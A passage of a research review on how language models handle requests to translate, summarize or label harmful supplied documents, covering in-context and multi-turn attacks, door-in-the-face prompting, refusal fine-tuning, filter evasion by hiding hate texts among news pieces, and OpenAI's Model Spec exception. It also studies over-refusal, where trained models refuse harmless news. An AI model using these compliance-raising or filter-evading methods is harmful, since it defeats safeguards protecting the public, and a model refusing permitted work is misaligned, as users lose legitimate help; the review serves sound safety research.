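The model covers only examples that begin with a harmful request, but its logic implies that a harmless exchange should have very little effect, since both kinds of behavior would produce much the same answer. This is hard to reconcile with the effect of the harmless document on Llama-2.

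Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2024) got a different result with harmful examples in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*. The examples worked on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B, but failed on Llama models. They made harmful replies from the Llama models more probable, but the probability levelled off, and the models stayed safe even with a very large number of examples. It is unclear why this differs from the 58% that Wei and colleagues report. Either way, a single harmful example did little or nothing to Llama-2 on AdvBench, while a single earlier summary had a large effect in Fu and colleagues' tests. The comparison is loose because getting a model to translate a supplied text may be easier than getting it to answer a harmful question.

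Harmful content in the prompt can affect newer models. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) found that after seeing 16 examples of bad behavior in one narrow area, models behaved badly on 1% to 24% of questions outside that area. Instructions to put safety first reduced the effect, and instructions to follow the context increased it.

### Newer tests of earlier turns

The closest study to the missing test comes from computer security. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 real security-forum questions that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Before each question, they inserted two invented replies to the same question, either both acceptances or both refusals.

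The models fully complied with 75.3% of the questions when asked directly, 57.8% after the invented refusals and 81.0% after the invented acceptances. The questions were the same in all three cases, which avoids the selection problem. The refusals had the larger effect. Yang and colleagues also found this effect when they repeated the test on a smaller scale, but they didn't find that acceptances raised compliance above the rate for direct questions.

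Fu and colleagues also tested 20 of the questions after an unrelated, harmless exchange about resetting a password. The models complied 67.5% of the time after this exchange, compared with 41.9% after refusing the same question and 76.9% after accepting it. Most of the gap between acceptance and refusal therefore remained when the accepted request was harmless, which favors persistence as the explanation. This smaller test didn't include asking the questions directly, so it can't separate how much the harmless exchange raised compliance from how much the refusals lowered it.

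Another result from the same paper is harder to explain by persistence. When Yang and colleagues put a series of invented helpful replies on the same task before a request, compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%. Compliance with harmless requests also fell slightly. The final request differed in form from the direct one, so the earlier replies may not account for the whole drop.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found even less consistency across models. The title refers to a persuasion technique in which someone asks for too much, gets a refusal and then asks for less. Jordan tested nine models with 60 requests for a negative opinion about a type of institution. Answering a harmless factual question first lowered compliance in all nine, by 17.8 points overall. Refusing an unrelated request first lowered compliance significantly in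 five models but raised it in two, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5.

Refusing a larger version of the same request raised compliance from 29.3% to 65.8% in Opus 5 but lowered it from 24.7% to 1.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine models complied more often after refusing a larger version than after refusing an unrelated request.

This may help explain Llama-2's sentiment results. Asking for a document's sentiment is a much smaller request than asking for a translation, and the answer is a judgement rather than a copy of the harmful text. A model can refuse to translate a document and then call it negative without contradicting itself. Jordan makes a similar argument about requests for opinions, and found no such gain when the smaller request was for usable material such as instructions or code. Jordan didn't test Llama-2, and the results vary so much between models that the explanation is only plausible.

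Early refusals seem to matter in longer conversations, but they don't always last. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) used an automated attacker that kept trying for five turns. It succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations but in only 6.6% of those where the model's first reply was a refusal. Fu and colleagues left out this kind of split. It has the weakness already mentioned, since the requests refused at the start may have been the worst ones.

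*Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that conversations ended at similar levels of harm whether the model began with a flat refusal or with partial help. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that refused at first became much more likely to comply as a hostile user persisted. Their replies kept getting less safe even when the user's later messages were less openly harmful. This is consistent with models building on their own earlier compliance, although the paper does not claim that the accumulated conversation is the only cause.

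## Training models to refuse such documents, and whether they should

Three members of the original team later tried to fix the problem with further training. In *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained two small Meta models, Llama-1-7B and Llama-2-7B, on examples of refusals and measured how often they still carried out tasks on harmful documents.

### Training on refusals

Each training example consisted of a task instruction, a harmful document and a refusal. The 2,000 documents came from the same two sources as before, jailbroken models and BeaverTails. Fu and colleagues generated the refusals by giving the documents to Llama-2-7B with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and keeping the replies that matched a list of refusal phrases. They wanted varied replies that fit each document, so they did not use a fixed refusal text.

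A model that sees only refusals in training may start refusing everything. Fu and colleagues therefore mixed between 10 and 2,000 refusals with 20,000 ordinary instructions and helpful responses from Alpaca, a public dataset for instruction tuning. For a single task, training minimizes

L = − Σ log p(y⁺ | x⁺) − Σ log p(y⁻ | a, x⁻)

The first sum runs over the ordinary examples, where x⁺ is an instruction and y⁺ its helpful response. The second runs over the refusals, where a is the task instruction, x⁻ the harmful document and y⁻ the refusal. The probability the model assigns to each reply is p. Lowering L makes both the helpful responses and the refusals more probable. The paper prints the formula without the minus signs, which must be a slip, because minimizing that version would make the desired replies less probable.

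Fu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful documents from the Diverse-Topic set, with instructions worded and placed differently from those in training. They don't say how they kept the test documents out of the training data. The first study's collection had many documents for the same request, so the training data could easily have included documents very similar to the test documents.

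The models also had a very different starting point from the Llama-2 in the first study, which refused most requests to work on harmful documents. The Llama-2 trained here with only 10 refusals carried out over 90% of such requests. Either Fu and colleagues began with a version that had no safety training, or the 20,000 ordinary examples undid most of it. They don't specify which.

### What carried over to other tasks

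In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained a model to refuse one task and tested it on the other four. The table shows the average task process rate on harmful documents, so a lower number means more refusals.

| Model and number of refusals | Trained on summarization | Sentiment | Translation | Capitalization | Next sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, 10 | 98.2% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 97.8% | 98.8% |
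| Llama-1, 100 | 86.8% | 90.8% | 87.0% | 82.0% | 88.8% |
| Llama-1, 500 | 57.5% | 41.8% | 36.3% | 49.3% | 34.5% |
| Llama-1, 1,000 | 46.5% | 69.0% | 32.3% | 46.3% | 33.0% |
| Llama-1, 2,000 | 22.0% | 56.8% | 34.0% | 41.3% | 33.5% |
| Llama-2, 10 | 93.5% | 94.3% | 93.0% | 93.8% | 97.3% |
| Llama-2, 100 | 55.3% | 73.3% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 59.3% |
| Llama-2, 500 | 38.0% | 54.8% | 54.3% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
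| Llama-2, 1,000 | 47.0% | 66.8% | 51.0% | 67.0% | 55.5% |
| Llama-2, 2,000 | 46.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% | 65.3% | 59.0% |

Refusals clearly carry over to other tasks. After training on 500 examples of refusing to summarize, Llama-2 carried out the other four tasks on only 38.0% of the documents, though it had seen no refusals of those tasks. The effect is still modest, since the chat model in the first study averaged about 13% on the same four tasks with the Full set. The documents and prompts differ, but the new training seems to have produced much less caution than Meta's own training.

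Fu and colleagues conclude that summarization is the best task to train on for both models, and that protecting the most vulnerable task therefore gives the best overall defence. For Llama-2, training on summarization gave the lowest rate with 100 or more refusals. For Llama-1, it did so only with 2,000, and with 500 it was the worst of the five tasks.

The general rule about vulnerable tasks doesn't hold up well even for Llama-2. In the first study, sentiment analysis was the second least guarded task on the Full set and translation was the best guarded. By that rule, training on sentiment should have worked better than training on translation, but it worked worse with 100, 500 and 1,000 refusals (by only half a point with 500). The columns are also not strictly comparable, because each trained model faced a different set of four tasks. The rates vary erratically too. Training Llama-1 on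 sentiment gave 41.8% with 500 refusals and 69.0% with 1,000, which suggests that repeating the experiment could shift some of these results by several points.

Training on a task didn't always protect that task either. After 500 examples of refusing to restore capitals in harmful documents, Llama-2 still did so for 75 of 100. To improve on this, Fu and colleagues tried mixed training, drawing the refusals equally from all five tasks. With the same total of 500 examples, the number of documents restored fell from 75 to 30 for Llama-2 and from 74 to 20 for Llama-1. They acknowledge that mixed training still left many harmful documents unblocked. They didn't try unequal shares of the tasks or test the defence against the in-context attacks from the first study.

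### The cost for harmless documents

Training a model to refuse is easy if it doesn't matter which requests it refuses. Fu and colleagues therefore checked for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless or legitimate requests, using 100 harmless texts from BeaverTails and 100 news articles. The table shows how many of each the models summarized after training on summarization alone.

| Refusals in training | Llama-1, BeaverTails | Llama-1, news | Llama-2, BeaverTails | Llama-2, news |
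|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 99 | 95 | 97 |
| 100 | 94 | 99 | 96 | 97 |
| 500 | 92 | 82 | 93 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 79 | 22 | 95 | 98 |
| 2,000 | 62 | 28 | 96 | 98 |

Llama-2 lost almost none of its ability to summarize news, but Llama-1 became close to useless for it. Llama-1's best result on harmful documents was the 22.0% after training on 2,000 refusals to summarize, but that version also refused 72 of every 100 news articles. Much of its apparent safety came from refusing documents of any kind.

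In the text of their paper, Fu and colleagues say that Llama-1 refused about 30% of the harmless BeaverTails texts and 80% of the news articles after training on 500 refusals, but their figures for summarization are 8% and 18%. They may be describing all the tasks together, or the results for 1,000 refusals, where the summarization figures are 21% and 78%.

Mixed training made Llama-1 perform worse. With 500 refusals, it summarized 29 news articles instead of 82. Llama-2 barely changed on news (96 instead of 97) and dropped slightly on the BeaverTails texts (87 instead of 93).

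The ordinary examples may explain part of the problem, because they were general instructions from Alpaca rather than harmless documents with the same five tasks. A model could lower L by learning to refuse whenever a task instruction comes with a long document, without learning to recognize harm. Training on harmful and harmless documents paired under the same instruction would remove that shortcut. It is unclear why Llama-2 didn't learn it. If it was the chat version, it had already learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and may have needed little further training.

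A developer can also put a separate filter in front of the model without changing the model itself. Chu and colleagues tested this by requesting translations of their 94 hate texts. When the filter checked each text by itself, every model gave harmful translations of at most 5.3% of the texts. Some filters failed when each text appeared among three harmless news pieces. GPT-5.2 behind Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, then gave harmful translations of 75.5% of the texts. Checking the input in chunks of at most 300 words reduced this to 3.2%. OpenAI's Moderation tool did well even without chunks, but it had an advantage because Chu and colleagues had selected texts that it flagged.

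Documents that are only partly harmful are also a problem for trained refusals. When Chu and colleagues reduced the harmful share of a 1,000-token text from 100% to 10%, Llama-2's rate of harmful translations rose by 34.4 percentage points. Real documents are often like this, with a few dangerous paragraphs in a long, otherwise harmless text.

### OpenAI's rule for supplied text

All this work assumes that a model should refuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, instead requires them to comply with limited requests to transform or analyze text the user has supplied, even if they would otherwise have to withhold the output. In the version of 27 October 2025, the rule covers translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar. Neither developers nor users can override it.

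OpenAI's main reason for allowing models to transform such documents is that a user who already has a text gains little from a transformed copy. Many other tools can also translate or reformat it. These tasks have legitimate uses too, and OpenAI names content moderation and annotation (labelling texts, often to train or test a classifier). Journalists and researchers who study extremist groups need the same kind of help. Refusals can hinder legitimate work. For example, Llama 3 refused to translate some of the toxic text that researchers wanted to pass to a classifier.

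The exception has limits:

- The model may use only material from the user's own input. It may not add disallowed content, fill in missing parts, or clarify or correct instructions meant for a harmful activity.
- The user has to supply the text itself. A link or a title isn't enough.
- The exception lifts only the rules on "restricted" content, such as dangerous instructions and private data, and "sensitive" content, such as erotica and gore. The rules against encouraging self-harm and facilitating crime still apply, so a model should refuse if the user reveals a criminal purpose.
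- It covers information and not actions.

The exception does not cover sexual content involving minors. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists it as the only kind of content that models may not even transform.

These limits can be hard to apply. A good summary of a rambling manual puts the steps in order and drops the distractions, which comes close to clarifying it. A translator has to decide what a garbled sentence means. OpenAI's two examples don't help with such cases, since one is a question in German about buying cannabis and the other is a list of alumni phone numbers to put in a spreadsheet.

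OpenAI has since revised the Spec twice. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users under 18, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest version, dated 29 October 2026, which reorganizes the guidance around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions "philosophically and practically similar", despite much rewording. The details above come from the 2025 text and may have changed.

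Anthropic takes a different approach in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior it intends for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. OpenAI's rule is therefore not an industry standard.

### The case for refusing

Chu and colleagues argue that a model should stop an ordinary task when it discovers that the material is harmful, as a conscientious person would. They mainly compare the model to human translators. They cite the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which in their account requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as texts on making weapons. They also cite the conviction of a man named Mehanna for supporting Al Qaeda, which rested partly on his translations of extremist books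 and videos for a website.

Fu and colleagues also argue that a translation can do harm that the original could not. If a model produces a French version of an English text on ways to bully people, the text can now hurt people in French-speaking communities. This is a good reply to OpenAI's main reason, that the user already has the text, because a translation can reach people who didn't have it. Even the user may gain a great deal from a translation, for example if they have a manual in Russian and can't read it.

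A defender of OpenAI's rule can answer that ordinary translation software would translate the same documents, so a chatbot's refusal does little to protect the new readers. That seems right for plain translation, but it is less convincing for a clear summary of a long technical document, which is harder to get elsewhere.

The comparison with human translators supports refusal less than Chu and colleagues suggest. A court that tries an extremist needs someone to translate the propaganda, and doing so serves the public interest. As they describe it, the code is about the harm a translation could do, which depends on who wants it and why. Mehanna likewise translated for a website that spread the material. Neither example shows that a translator should refuse a text because of its content alone.

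A model usually has no information about who is asking or why. OpenAI concludes that the model should generally comply and that the company should address misuse in other ways, such as monitoring for unusual activity and blocking specific requests. One could instead argue that a model should refuse the most dangerous material by default, and that developers should give moderators and researchers separate access. This would protect against the worst cases, but it would exclude people who have good reasons but no institution behind them, such as a student translating a threatening letter to a relative, who is unlikely to apply for special access.

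Whether models should refuse these requests depends largely on how many come from people who intend harm, and how much a refusal would hinder them. None of the refusal tests measures either. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that real requests may differ from theirs in tone, context and intent. OpenAI's position looks stronger for hate speech and insults, which are common and easy to translate by other means. But a single successful misuse of a detailed weapons manual could do more harm than many unnecessary refusals.

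### Reading a process rate as a safety score

Someone who thinks models should refuse such documents would consider Llama-2's low translation rate in the first study its best result. But under OpenAI's rule, many of those refusals to translate would be errors, and even the higher rate for summarization would be too low.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that published rules help people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". Chu and colleagues call GPT-5.2 less safe than GPT-4 Turbo because it gave a higher rate of harmful replies, but some of those replies were translations and summaries of the kind OpenAI wants its models to provide. The higher rate therefore isn't enough to establish that training failed. The Spec also can't show that GPT-5.2 behaved as intended in each case, since OpenAI describes it as a target that its models don't fully meet.

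Some results are failures on either view. GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies to 35.4% of requests to complete and extend a harmful text, and to 17.9% of requests for ways to spread one. OpenAI's exception covers neither task, because both require the model to write something new. Chu and colleagues also scored how closely each harmful reply kept to the supplied text, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Harmful translations and summaries averaged over 4.9, while harmful posts in the style of the text averaged about 3.0. Under OpenAI's rule, a score like this would be more useful than a process rate, because it helps distinguish repeating harmful content from adding to it.

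Refusing sentiment analysis, by contrast, is hard to defend on either view. A one-word label doesn't bring the text to new readers or make a manual easier to use, and labelling harmful text is a large part of a moderator's work. Yet Fu and colleagues count a refusal to label a harmful document as a success for their defence, just like a refusal to translate it. An average over all their tasks therefore gives credit for some refusals that protect nobody.
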